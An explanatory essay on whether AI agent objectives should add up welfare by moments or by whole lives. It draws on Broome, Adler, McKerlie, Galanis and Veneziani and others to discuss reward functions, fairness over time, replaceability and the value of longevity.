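# Adding up welfare by moments or by lives in the objectives of AI agents

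## What are the two ways of adding up welfare?

Welfare aggregation is the problem of combining the welfare of many people, at many times, into one judgement of how good an outcome is. Welfare, or wellbeing, means how well things go for someone. A health ministry faces this problem when it compares two vaccination programmes whose benefits fall on different people in different decades. An engineer faces it when writing the objective for an AI agent that will affect the same people for years. One common procedure is to work out how good things are for everybody at each moment, then combine the moments. The other is to work out how well each person's whole life goes, then combine the lives.

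Most economists who evaluate policies follow the first procedure, as the Oxford philosopher John Broome observes in *Population, separability, and discounting*, a seminar talk. They value the world in 2025, then in 2026, and so on, and add up the yearly values, usually giving less weight to later years. The standard objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, similarly adds up one reward per time step. Many moral theories start from whole lives instead.

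### The person-time grid

The difference is easier to see in a person-time grid, which has one row for each person and one column for each time step. Each cell holds one person's welfare at one time. The grid below covers two people and two times, with totals in the margins.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Column total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

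Person 1 starts well and then does worse, while person 2 starts with nothing and ends well. The rows each sum to 4, the columns sum to 3 and 5, and the total is 8 either way.

Each cell in the table above gives a person's momentary welfare, which is how well off they are at one time. Broome calls this temporal wellbeing in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*. Lifetime welfare is how good a person's life as a whole is for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *well being* notes that philosophers use both notions, and other people use both when they speak of a bad year in a good life. The table treats lifetime welfare as the row total, which is an assumption about what makes a life good and not part of the definition of lifetime welfare.

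Adding the numbers makes sense only if welfare has a unit that is the same for everyone, so that a rise from 0 to 1 for person 1 is as large as a rise from 3 to 4 for person 2. Broome therefore assumes a cardinal scale (one on which the sizes of differences mean something) that allows comparison between people. The position of zero also matters when outcomes differ in how many people live or for how long. Adding 10 to every filled cell raises the total by 40 in a grid with four filled cells and by 50 in a grid with five, which can reverse their ranking. In one example in his talk, Broome sets zero at the level below which it would be better for a person to die than to go on living.

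Grids for real populations have gaps, because people are born and die at different times. Broome fills the gaps with the symbol Ω, which means that the person does not exist at that time. If a third person comes into existence at time 2 and has welfare 2, that person's row is Ω, 2. Ω is not a number, and it differs from zero welfare because a person with zero welfare is alive. How to treat Ω when adding up welfare is therefore an ethical question. A plain sum skips the cells marked Ω, which is one answer to that question.

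### Columns first or rows first

Broome names the two procedures in *The value of living longer*. The "snapshot approach" values each column of the grid, which shows people's welfare at one time, and then combines the columns. The resulting ranking of outcomes is a per-timestep order. The "people approach" values each row, which shows one person's welfare over time, and then combines the rows. The resulting ranking is a per-person order.

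Each approach works only under a condition. For the snapshot approach, it must be possible to value a column without looking at the other columns, and the column values must together settle the value of the whole grid. Broome calls this double condition separability of times. Separability of lives is the matching condition on rows. To put both in symbols, write G for the overall value of the grid and g₁₂ for the entry of person 1 at time 2, which is either a welfare number or Ω. For two people and two times:

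Separability of times: G = F( a₁(g₁₁, g₂₁), a₂(g₁₂, g₂₂) )

Separability of lives: G = H( b₁(g₁₁, g₁₂), b₂(g₂₁, g₂₂) )

The function a₁ turns the first column into a single number, a₂ does the same for the second, and F combines the two results. The functions b₁ and b₂ do this for the rows, and H combines their results. Both F and H must be increasing, so raising the value of one column (or row) while the others stay the same makes the whole better. With P people and T times, F combines T column values, each calculated from P cells, and H combines P row values, each calculated from T cells. Broome allows one exception for someone who never exists, whose row is Ω throughout and need not have a numerical value.

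Neither formula requires addition. A column's value could be the average welfare at that time, or the welfare of whoever is worst off. But separability of times rules out any case in which the better way to fill one column depends on what is in another. Suppose an evaluator wants the two lives to come out equal, and the first column gives 3 to person 1 and 0 to person 2. This evaluator would rather have the second column give them 1 and 4 than 4 and 1, because the lifetime totals would then be 4 and 4 instead of 7 and 1. If the first column had been 0 and 3, the preference would be reversed. No value attached to the second column alone can produce both preferences, so this evaluator has a per-person order and cannot have a per-timestep one.

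Broome finds separability of lives plausible. It follows from what he calls the principle of personal good, which holds that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off each person is. He rejects separability of times, mainly because valuing each time separately cannot account for the view that one long life is better than several short ones in succession.

In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2025) draws a closely related distinction between "lifetime welfarism" and "time-slice welfarism", where a slice may be a moment or a longer stage of life. He defends the lifetime version. His time-slice views are a little narrower than per-timestep orders in one respect. They require that shuffling the welfare numbers among people and times leave the value of the outcome the same, as long as nobody's lifespan changes. A per-timestep order in Broome's sense can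 treat dates unequally, as discounting does.

An order can satisfy both separability conditions, but this narrows the options considerably. Broome cites a 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman, which he applies to a fixed population: if times and lives are both separable, overall value must be a sum of the values of the times. Anyone who wants to value each time on its own and each life on its own must therefore add, though the theorem doesn't determine what to add. Adding up the square roots of all the cells, for example, also satisfies both formulas, but the value of a row is then a sum of square roots, not the amount of welfare in the life.

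### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes a series of choices and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. At each time step, it has a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then supplies a new state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses using a rule called a policy, which assigns each state an action or a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. Because chance affects what happens, training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return, which is the average return over possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

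Suppose a controller divides a limited supply of heat between two flats, each with one tenant, and comfort is the only kind of welfare at stake. The state might be the two room temperatures and the hour, and an action is a division of the heat. The designer sets the reward for each hour to the tenants' combined comfort in that hour. If their comfort follows the grid above, the controller's reward is 3 in the first hour and 5 in the second, so its return is 8.

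Designers often give later rewards less weight. They choose a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, and multiply by it once more for each further step into the future:

Return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the return in the heating example is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. One reason to discount is that the plain total can be infinite in a task with no last step, whereas the discounted total is always finite if γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed bounds. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a more general form in which the discount factor may depend on what has just happened. A factor of 1 at every step gives the plain total, a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a factor that sometimes drops to 0 can represent a task made up of separate episodes, such as games of chess.

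The title of Bowling and colleagues' paper refers to the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues work out which consistency conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

The link between returns and the grid is now short. Suppose the reward at each step depends only on people's welfare at that step, so that some function r turns each column into a number. The return is then

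r(column 1) + γ r(column 2) + γ² r(column 3) + …

This has the form that separability of times requires. The value of the first column is r(column 1), the value of the second is γ r(column 2), and the function F that combines them is addition. A return of this kind is therefore a per-timestep order whatever the designer chooses for r, such as total comfort, average comfort or the comfort of the colder tenant. If two grids earn the same reward at every step, they have the same return, even if one gives all the good hours to one tenant and the other splits them between the tenants.

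The argument holds only if the reward does not depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues call a reward Markov if it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. But if the designer adds a running record of each tenant's comfort to the state, even a Markov reward can depend on that record. The reward at a step is then no longer a function of one column, and the return need not be a per-timestep order.

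### When the order of addition makes no difference

In the heating example, the undiscounted return of 8 is also the sum of the two tenants' lifetime totals (treating the two hours as their whole lives). This is no accident of the numbers. Take any finite grid, let the value of a row be the plain sum of its cells, let the value of a column be the plain sum of its cells, and give every row and column the same weight. Then

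sum over people of (sum over times) = sum over times of (sum over people)

because each side counts every filled cell exactly once. The two procedures give every grid the same score, so they rank all grids in the same way. Adler obtains this result for people with fixed lifespans. If lifetime wellbeing is the sum of wellbeing in the slices, then lifetime utilitarianism and time-slice utilitarianism coincide. The equality holds for grids with different numbers of filled cells too, provided that the sum skips Ω and charges nothing for it. Uncertainty does not disturb it either, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

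Under complete utilitarianism, as Broome defines it, the value of an outcome is this grand total of all the wellbeing that anyone enjoys at any time. In his talk, Broome calls it "total complete utilitarianism", which separates two claims. "Complete" means that the value of a life is the sum of its moments, and "total" means that the value of the world is the sum of its lives. The theory is both a per-timestep view and a per-person view. A designer who accepts it can use undiscounted total welfare at each step as the reward and doesn't need to track who received what.

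The drawback is that the score does not depend on how welfare is arranged across people and times. If one cell held 8 and the other three held 0, the grid would score the same as the one in the table, even though one of the two people would have zero welfare at both times.

Someone who rejects complete utilitarianism will usually reject at least one of the assumptions behind the agreement. Five of them matter most.

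- Equal gains in welfare have equal value, whoever receives them. Prioritarians deny this. They hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, and so they pass welfare through a curved function before adding across people. As Adler points out, applying the curve to each lifetime total and applying it to each time slice need not give the same ranking. The same difficulty arises in machine learning. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a policy by sorting its expected returns on several objectives from lowest to highest and taking a weighted sum, and the paper notes that no set of single-number rewards, one per step, adds up to this score.
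- A new life carries no price. Some theories of population subtract a fixed amount, the neutral level for adding a life, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding the lives together. The subtraction belongs to a row of the grid and has no obvious column. Subtracting a smaller amount at every time step is a different policy, because it charges more for a long life than for a short one.
- The value of a life is the sum of its moments. The philosopher David Velleman rejects this in *Well-Being and Time*, where he argues that the amount of momentary wellbeing in a life does not in general determine how good the life is.
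- Every time has the same weight. A discount factor attaches weights to dates. People live at different dates, so, as Broome observes, unequal weights for times bring unequal weights for people with them.
- The grid is finite. With an endless future the grand total may be infinite or undefined, and even where every row and every column has a finite sum, adding by rows and adding by columns can lead to different totals.

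## Should fairness be judged at each moment or over whole lives?

Once the distribution of welfare counts, judging by moments and judging by lives can give different answers, even about outcomes in which the same people exist and live equally long. Broome gives a simple example. In one world, some people have welfare 1 throughout their lives and others have 2. In the other world, everyone has 1 when young and 2 when old. Four overlapping lives of two periods each are enough to set it out:

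| World | Person | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal lives | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 2 |
| | 2 | Ω | 2 | 2 | Ω | Ω | 4 |
| | 3 | Ω | Ω | 1 | 1 | Ω | 2 |
| | 4 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal lives | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 3 |
| | 2 | Ω | 1 | 2 | Ω | Ω | 3 |
| | 3 | Ω | Ω | 1 | 2 | Ω | 3 |
| | 4 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At time 1, both worlds contain one person, with welfare 1. At times 2, 3 and 4, both contain one person with welfare 1 and one with welfare 2. At time 5, both contain one person, with welfare 2. If the value of a column doesn't depend on who has which number, the two worlds are equally good at every time, and separability of times makes them equally good overall. This holds for every per-timestep order that is impartial between people, whatever function it applies to the columns and whatever discount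 factor it uses.

Broome thinks this verdict is wrong, because equality between people's lifetime wellbeing is valuable and only the second world has it. Both worlds have an equally large gap between contemporaries at each time, though in the second world the gap is between old and young.

A score that adds up the square roots of people's lifetime totals distinguishes the two worlds. Each pair of neighbouring lives contributes √2 + √4 ≈ 3.41 in the first world and √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46 in the second, so the second world scores higher. If the score instead adds up the square roots of welfare at each moment, every pair contributes 1 + 1 + √2 + √2 ≈ 4.83 in both worlds.

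### One curve applied in two places

The square root is a concave function, meaning that each further unit of input adds less to the output than the one before. Prioritarians use curves of this kind. Write φ for any increasing concave function and gᵢₜ for the welfare of person i at time t. With sums running only over the times when a person is alive, the two scores are:

Momentary score: M = Σᵢ Σₜ φ(gᵢₜ)

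Lifetime score: L = Σᵢ φ( Σₜ gᵢₜ )

The weight of a small gain depends on the recipient's welfare at that moment in M, and on their lifetime total in L. Suppose one unit of benefit can go to either Ines or Tom. Ines has a welfare of 1 now and a lifetime total of 12, while Tom has 3 now and a lifetime total of 5. With square roots, M rises more if Ines gets the benefit (0.41, compared with 0.27 for Tom), but L rises more if Tom gets it (0.21, compared with 0.14 for Ines).

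The conflict between M and L arises for any curved φ. If some of a person's welfare shifts from one time to another and the lifetime total stays the same, L does not change. For M to agree with L in every such case, φ(a) + φ(b) would have to depend only on a + b, and the only increasing functions with that property are straight lines. A straight line gives no priority to the worse off, so anyone who wants such priority must decide whether to apply it to moments or to lives. An engineer who sets a heating controller's hourly reward to the sum of the square roots of the tenants' comfort is applying it to moments.

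M also depends on how long a time step is. If a step covers ten years, M doesn't reflect any unevenness within the decade. If a step covers a whole life, each row has one cell and M is the same as L.

### The case for comparing whole lives

Most egalitarian philosophers compare whole lives. Galanis and Veneziani's *Equality of when?* (2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's statement that an egalitarian principle concerns people's prospects for "their lives as a whole, from birth to death". Adler, a prioritarian, also compares whole lives.

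One argument for judging fairness over whole lives is that nobody can tell whether a present gap is fair without knowing what came before it. The person with less today may have had more earlier, or may have freely made a choice that led to the gap. Bidadanure (2016), in *Making sense of age-group justice*, regards this kind of fairness as the main reason theories about the distribution of goods look at complete lives. A second argument is that everyone ages. A grant for students under 35 gives nothing to people of 60, but if the scheme lasts, each generation benefits in turn. The philosopher Norman Daniels concludes that an institution can treat the young and the old differently and still treat people equally over time. But if the government abolishes the grant, the next generation does get less.

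Whole lives also have natural boundaries, which shorter spans lack. Bidadanure discusses a case in which one person is slightly better off than another in every twenty-year period. When the same lives are divided into ten-year periods, the advantage alternates between the two people. Compensating the person who is worse off over twenty years may therefore widen the gap in half of the ten-year periods. Without a reason to prefer one length of period, it is unclear who, if anyone, is owed compensation.

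### Lives that take turns

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie challenged the focus on whole lives in 1989. He described a feudal society in which masters and servants change places every twenty years. He later described a society in which old people live in miserable, overcrowded retirement homes while the young live in comfort. The old once enjoyed the same comfort, and the young will end up in the same homes. In both societies, lifetime welfare is equal but there is great inequality at any given time, and many people find both objectionable.

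Galanis and Veneziani give an example in which each life has four stages. Half the people have welfare 10, 10, 0, 0 and the other half have 0, 0, 10, 10. Each life totals 20, as it would if everyone had 5 at every stage, so a pure lifetime egalitarian has no preference between the two distributions.

Simultaneous-segments equality requires everyone alive at the same date to have the same welfare. Corresponding-segments equality requires people to have the same welfare at the same stage of life, so it compares one person's old age with another's even if they live centuries apart. Only the simultaneous standard fits a per-timestep order. In Broome's example, the world of equal lives meets the corresponding standard and the world of unequal lives doesn't, although both worlds have the same welfare levels at each time.

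The corresponding standard does not fit a per-person order either. If one person's life goes 10, 0, the standard favours giving a contemporary 10, 0 over 0, 10. If the first life goes 0, 10, the preference is reversed, so no value assigned to the second life alone can explain both judgements. Lifetime equality avoids this problem because the evaluator needs only one number for each life. Broome goes further and argues that the badness of inequality is part of people's own wellbeing, because inequality is unfair to individuals. On that view, valuing equality is compatible with separability of lives.

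Both segment standards also have a serious weakness. The society that takes turns has a gap of 10 at all four stages, but so does a society in which half the people always have 10 and the other half always have 0. If we simply add up the gaps, as most writers on the subject do, the two societies are equally unequal. We could let a later gap in the opposite direction cancel an earlier one, but then we would be comparing lifetime totals.

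Galanis and Veneziani raise two further objections to simultaneous equality. In the first, a group of people have welfare that rises through life in exactly the same way. If all of them are born on the same day, they are always equal. If one is born a few months later, an inequality appears, though everyone still has an identical life. The second starts from a world in which each generation has welfare 1, 2, 3, 4. A proposed nuclear plant would raise everyone's welfare above 100 until it exploded at time 10, after which everyone would have 0. Simultaneous equality favours building the plant because contemporaries would always be equal, even though people born early would have splendid lives and people born after the explosion would have nothing.

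Galanis and Veneziani prefer the corresponding standard as the goal for an equal society. When everyone lives for the same number of stages, it guarantees equal lifetime totals and rules out taking turns within a generation. They support this choice with a model in which each person lives for two periods, generations continue without end, and society divides its output between consumption and investment. In this model, making the worst-off generation as well off as possible produces lifetime and corresponding equality, but not simultaneous equality. The corresponding standard still permits McKerlie's city with its miserable retirement homes. Galanis and Veneziani accept this, replying that such a pattern may be imprudent or leave people with too little in old age, but that nobody is worse off than anyone else over a whole life.

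How much McKerlie's cases prove depends on what makes them disturbing. The castes differ in power as well as in welfare. Bidadanure argues that domination, segregation and contempt are wrong while they last and that a later reversal doesn't cancel them, because equality is partly about how people relate to one another. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the castes may violate freedom or community, but not egalitarian justice. On either account, a critic can condemn the castes without requiring equal welfare at each moment. A cleaner test compares welfare levels alone, with 10, 10, 0, 0 for one person and 0, 0, 10, 10 for the other, but it makes a less compelling case. If both people freely chose their pattern from equal starting points, it is hard to say who has a complaint.

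### Priority for bad moments

Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, draws a different lesson from these cases. He argues that if we take the objections to lifetime equality seriously, we should give priority to the worse off instead of valuing equality as such. On this view, the retirement homes are bad because the people in them are miserable, whether or not anyone else is comfortable. This also avoids the levelling-down objection that anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making the better off miserable when nobody gains.

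Priority for the worse off can also be applied to lives or to moments. *Priority and Time* (McKerlie 1997) distinguishes a lifetime view, which favours people whose lives as a whole are bad, from a time-specific view, which favours people during their bad periods. The score M is a simple form of the time-specific view. The time-specific view has no bias towards the present, so if the same resources could relieve one person's severe pain in the future or another's milder pain today, it favours the future sufferer. It also needs no separate rules for contemporaries and for people at the same stage of life, since the weight of a benefit depends only on how well the recipient is doing at the time.

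McKerlie considers a variant that gives priority to urgent needs. Suppose one patient is in the most pain, while a second has less pain but a worse life overall at present. The time-specific view seems to imply that the second patient should get the painkiller, while the needs view implies that the first should. McKerlie warns that the needs view could lead us to neglect the very old. They still need health and comfort, but they may no longer count as having needs connected with careers or raising children, so their remaining interests could lose out to the needs of the young.

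Time-specific priority can oppose a bad period that leads to a better one for the same person, even when that person's life improves overall. Suppose someone has welfare 4 in each of two periods, and a gruelling training course would change this to 0 and then 9 without affecting anyone else. If lifetime welfare is the sum of the moments, the training improves the person's life from 8 to 9. With square roots, M falls from 4 to 3, so an evaluator who follows M would oppose the training, against the interests of the only person concerned. This violates Pareto over people, the rule that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for none. L always satisfies this rule.

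Some defenders of priority accept that it applies within a single life. *Dimensions of Equality* (McKerlie, 2001) argues that egalitarian values can reasonably govern choices about one person, and that this is easier to defend for priority than for equality. Kappel describes a person whose wellbeing will fall tomorrow unless we prevent it. We could instead give the same person an equally large improvement some days later, but Kappel expects people sympathetic to priority to prevent the fall. That intuition supports giving some extra weight to bad moments, but it doesn't determine how much. Adding up the square roots of welfare at each moment gives them a great deal. A life with welfare of 4 at one moment and 0 at another then scores the same as a life with 1 at both, which contains half as much welfare.

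### Counting both moments and lives

McKerlie also outlines a way to combine the two kinds of priority. First work out how much value a life contains, giving extra weight to benefits that arrive at bad times. Then give priority to people whose lives contain little value. In symbols, with a second concave function ψ:

Combined score: Σᵢ ψ( Σₜ φ(gᵢₜ) )

The table below gives the three scores for two people over four stages, with square roots for both functions.

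| Distribution | Momentary score M | Lifetime score L | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people have 5, 5, 5, 5 | 17.89 | 8.94 | 5.98 |
| They take turns: 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 10, 10 | 12.65 | 8.94 | 5.03 |
| One has 10, 10, 10, 10 and the other 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12.65 | 6.32 | 3.56 |

Only the combined score ranks taking turns below steady equality and above permanent inequality, as many people would. It gives a per-person order, because it values each life separately before combining them. With a curved ψ it does not give a per-timestep order, so an evaluator has to keep track of each person's past. It also has the same difficulty with training, since the weighted value of the trainee's life still falls from 4 to 3.

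Another kind of mixed view sets a floor. Bidadanure, following Daniels, holds that people should have a normal range of opportunities for their age at every stage, in addition to fair shares over a lifetime. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, supports such floors with an argument about autonomy, the ability to live by one's own values. He rates autonomy from 0 to 5, where 0 means a person lacks even its basic conditions, and compares a life rated 2 in its first half and 3 in its second with a life rated 5 and then 0. Both total 5, but only half of the second life is autonomous, and Cass doubts that the extra autonomy in that half makes up for its absence in the other. He applies the same reasoning to a society that makes free speech more valuable to everyone else by silencing the elderly.

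A floor allows more compensation than M does, because people can accept hard years for the sake of better ones as long as they stay above the minimum. But a strict floor would rule out a painful operation that saves someone's life while temporarily taking away normal opportunities. Cass suggests allowing a temporary drop below the floor when it is needed to preserve the person's capacity for autonomy.

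Kappel also examines a priority view based only on the future, which at each moment gives priority to those whose lives will go worse from then on. He notes that this view may be hard to turn into policy because it keeps changing the goal. In the example of taking turns, halfway through, one person has had 20 and the other nothing, and the plan is to give the second person the remaining 20. A planner who ignores the past would instead split the 20 evenly, making the lifetime totals 30 and 10.

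### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that it matters whether a loss and a later gain fall within one life. A prudent person accepts some pain at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. Utilitarians extend this way of choosing to society as a whole, so a larger gain to one person can outweigh a loss to another. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The later benefit compensates the dentist's patient for the pain, but someone who suffers for a stranger's benefit gets no compensation.

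The objection supports L, which adds up welfare within each life and applies its curve only to the lifetime totals. It counts against M as much as against utilitarianism, because shuffling welfare levels among people and times leaves M unchanged, so the boundaries between persons make no difference to it. A prioritarian who cites the separateness of persons therefore has a reason to prefer lifetimes. That reason is weaker if lives are less unified than they seem, as Derek Parfit's view of personal identity implies.

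Utilitarians reply that a sacrifice can be justified without compensation. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts uncompensated costs. R. M. Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's interests is a way to show equal concern for each person. Utilitarians can also care about each person separately and regret a loss to one even when a gain to another outweighs it.

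Refusing to add small benefits across people can leave everyone worse off. Parfit imagines a community of just over a million people that must choose, once for each member, between giving that member an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Refusing to add the minutes together means always choosing the year, so everyone gains one year. Everyone would gain about two years if the community always chose the minutes, because a year contains roughly half a million minutes. Parfit proposes adding benefits across people but giving more weight to the worse off. L does this too, so the argument gives no reason to abandon lifetime priority for plain utilitarianism.

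### People, places and times

The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that any single unit will work in every case. In his own example of taking turns, one man prospers for forty years while another begs in the streets, and then they swap. Yet he did not conclude that we should stop comparing whole lives. In *Inequality* (1993), he wrote that several views about equality over time are each plausible in some cases and implausible in others.

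Temkin's *Rationality with Respect to People, Places, and Times* (2015) questions the assumption that a rational evaluator must treat people, places, and times alike. He argues that people should sometimes take priority over both places and times, and times over places. If a mining town empties out while every former resident does better elsewhere, for instance, few people would count the town's decline as a loss that offsets the residents' gains. But Temkin also thinks that times should sometimes take priority over people, because spreading high-quality life across different times can be valuable apart from its value to the individuals who live then. If he is right, an argument for adding up welfare in a certain way across people does not automatically apply to adding it up across times.

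## Is a new person as good as a longer life?

When lives can differ in length, judging by moments and judging by lives can lead to different conclusions, even for an evaluator who does not care about equality. People live much longer than they did two hundred years ago, and most of us consider this one of the great benefits of economic development. Broome argues that a per-timestep order cannot give this benefit its full value.

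His example is a simplified demographic transition. In a real one, the death rate falls some decades before the birth rate, so the population grows in the meantime. Broome removes the growth to isolate longevity. Two people are alive at every time, both before and after the transition, and everyone always has welfare w. Before the transition people live for two periods, and afterwards they live for four. A grid of four periods is enough to show the contrast:

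| World | Person | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lives | 1 | w | w | w | w | 4w |
| | 2 | w | w | w | w | 4w |
| Short lives | 1 | w | w | Ω | Ω | 2w |
| | 2 | w | w | Ω | Ω | 2w |
| | 3 | Ω | Ω | w | w | 2w |
| | 4 | Ω | Ω | w | w | 2w |

Persons 3 and 4 never exist in the world of long lives. At every time, each world contains two people with welfare w. A per-timestep order that is impartial between people must therefore rank the two worlds as equally good. Broome thinks the world of long lives is better, and that comparing the worlds one time at a time cannot show this because it leaves out how long each person lives.

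A per-timestep order can count one benefit of living longer, which is the welfare a person has during the extra time. But it would count that welfare the same way if a new person had it instead, and most people think extending a life is better, at least within limits, than starting another.

### Replaceability

Suppose an agent runs an animal sanctuary with room for two goats, and its reward at each step is the total welfare of the goats alive at that step. An old goat will live for two more years if she gets treatment. If she doesn't, she will die painlessly and the agent will breed a kid that is equally happy over those two years. Both policies earn the same return. If the treatment is even slightly unpleasant, the agent earns a higher return by letting the old goat die. An agent rewarded the same way for the welfare of people would be indifferent between keeping a person alive and replacing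 her with an equally happy new person.

The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) presents this reasoning as "the replaceability argument" about killing animals. Whether a utilitarian accepts it depends on whose good counts. On the total view, we should maximise total welfare even if the best way to do so is to create new beings. On the prior existence view, we should count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. This view protects the old goat, because the kid's existence depends on the decision. But on this view the kid's welfare would count in full if its birth were already certain, so a designer could not calculate the reward from welfare levels alone.

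The argument also applies to whole populations. richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, quotes a case from the philosopher Simon Knutsson in which someone can kill every human and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines. If the replacements would have slightly more welfare in total, traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right.

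### Accepting the result

Broome uses "separatism" for the view that times are separable and that the two worlds in the table are equally good. A separatist values each piece of welfare but doesn't care which pieces belong to the same life. Complete utilitarianism is the simplest separatist theory. Broome finds separatism implausible but thinks it could have a philosophical basis. He describes it as an extreme version of Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is not what matters.

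Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, reconstructs one of Parfit's arguments. Surgeons divide a dying patient's brain and transplant each half into a healthy body. Two people wake up, and both remember the patient's life. If only the left half had survived, the patient would have lived on as the left-brained person and had reason to care about that person's future as his own. The success of the other transplant doesn't change his relation to the left-brained person, so he still has that reason. By the same argument, he also has reason to care about the right-brained person. But he cannot be both, since they are two different people, so something other than identity must justify his concern.

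Some philosophers resist by describing the case differently, for example by holding that two people shared the original body all along. Kowalczyk replies that every account has trouble with such cases, and he compares personal identity with mass in Newtonian physics. In Newton's theory, momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same in every frame of reference. In special relativity, one quantity satisfies the first principle and another satisfies the second, but none satisfies both. Once we know this, the question of which quantity is really mass has little substance. Kowalczyk thinks the question of which person the patient becomes is similar, and that nothing morally important can depend on such a question.

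Even if this is right, it doesn't establish separatism. As Kowalczyk points out, mental and physical continuity between the stages of a life could still matter, and so could patterns such as failure followed by redemption. An evaluator could prefer a woman's survival to the creation of a new person because she would keep her memories and projects, without giving any weight to identity. A separatist has to deny that any such connection between times affects the value of the whole.

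Separatism also makes it harder to resist the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Kowalczyk compares 10 billion people who live for 100 good years with 365 trillion people who live for one good day. Both worlds contain the same number of good days, so a separatist who adds up welfare must rank them as equal, and must rank the second as better if its people become slightly happier. Kowalczyk thinks people who reject separatism should accept this too if the long lives are psychologically disunified, perhaps because everyone is brainwashed each year. That step is less secure, because the days within each year would still be connected.

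One can also doubt the value of longevity without being a separatist. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, rejects complete utilitarianism but sees no advantage in fewer, longer lives. MacLean compares two worlds with the same constant population, where everyone lives in good health to 80 in one and to 100 in the other. Over 500 years, more people live in the 80-year world. MacLean leans towards that world, partly because young people and immigrants renew a culture, and partly because extra years rarely add value to a life that is already full. One more weekend at the beach, for example, doesn't change how good someone's life was.

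The point about young people concerns how well a society functions, which Broome's example holds fixed. The point about full lives is a real disagreement, though perhaps a limited one, since Broome is unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another 100 years would be better than having a new person live for 100 years. MacLean's view doesn't support a per-timestep order either, because on that view the value of an extra year depends on how much of a life the person has already had.

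### Spreading longevity over the moments

Someone who values longevity could try to keep the snapshot approach by treating a long life expectancy as part of a person's health, and so as part of their welfare at every moment. Broome calls this strategy dispersion. He says it needs a justification, because anyone who already knew the value of a whole grid could divide that value into arbitrary pieces and assign them to dates, but this wouldn't help anyone work out the value in the first place.

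Broome tests dispersion on another pair of worlds. In both, two people are alive at every time, and everyone has the same basic level of welfare. In the even world, everyone lives for two years. In the mixed world, one of the two people alive at any time has a three-year life and the other has a one-year life. Over six years, the mixed world contains two people who live for three years and six who live for one.

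| | Even world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| People over six years | 6 | 8 |
| Average length of life | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Lengths of life added up at any one time | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Years remaining, added up over all six years | 18 | 18 |

Broome sets aside the value of equality and argues that anyone who values longevity should prefer the even world, because it divides the same amount of living among fewer people. But if we add the length of each person's life to their welfare at every moment, the two worlds have the same total at every time. If we instead add the years each person has left, the worlds' overall totals are still equal. Counting the current year, a two-year life contributes 2 + 1 = 3, a three-year life 6 and a one-year life 1, so both worlds total 18.

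The repair fails because people who live longer appear in more snapshots. If every year of a life of length L carries a bonus b(L), the total bonus for that life is L × b(L). If the yearly bonus equals the length of the life, the total is L², which is 9 for a three-year life and 1 for each one-year life. The larger totals from long lives therefore offset the smaller totals from short ones.

Broome does not rule out that some other form of dispersion could work. A bonus of −n/L in each year of a life lasting L years would formally work, because it adds up to −n for every life, however long. The mixed world would then score lower because it contains more lives. But this just spreads a fixed deduction for each life evenly over its years, and an evaluator would need to know when someone will die to calculate the first year's amount.

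### Deducting a loss at death

The philosopher Iwao Hirose suggested a different fix, which Broome describes in his talk. When people die, they lose the rest of the life they could have had, so Hirose proposed subtracting that loss from the value of the world at the time of death. Suppose everyone could live for four periods. In Broome's staggered version of the short-lives world, one person dies in each period and loses two further periods at w, so each period is worth 2w − 2w = 0. In the long-lives world nobody loses anything and each period is worth 2w, so that world ranks higher, as Broome wants.

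Broome objects that subtracting the years someone loses by dying counts those years twice. If the person lives longer, the total already includes their welfare in the extra years. *How to value a person's life* (Broome, 2022) argues that the value of extending someone's life is the total welfare they have during the added time, unless there is a good reason to value it differently.

The double counting can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose one person is born in each period, and everyone has two good periods at w. In the first world they then die, while in the second they live for two more periods, which are miserable and together lower their lifetime welfare by ½w. Everyone is better off in the first world, with lifetime welfare of 2w instead of 1.5w. But Hirose's deduction makes each period worth 0 in the first world and 2w − ½w = 1.5w in the second. An agent with this objective would prolong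 people's lives even though this makes them worse off.

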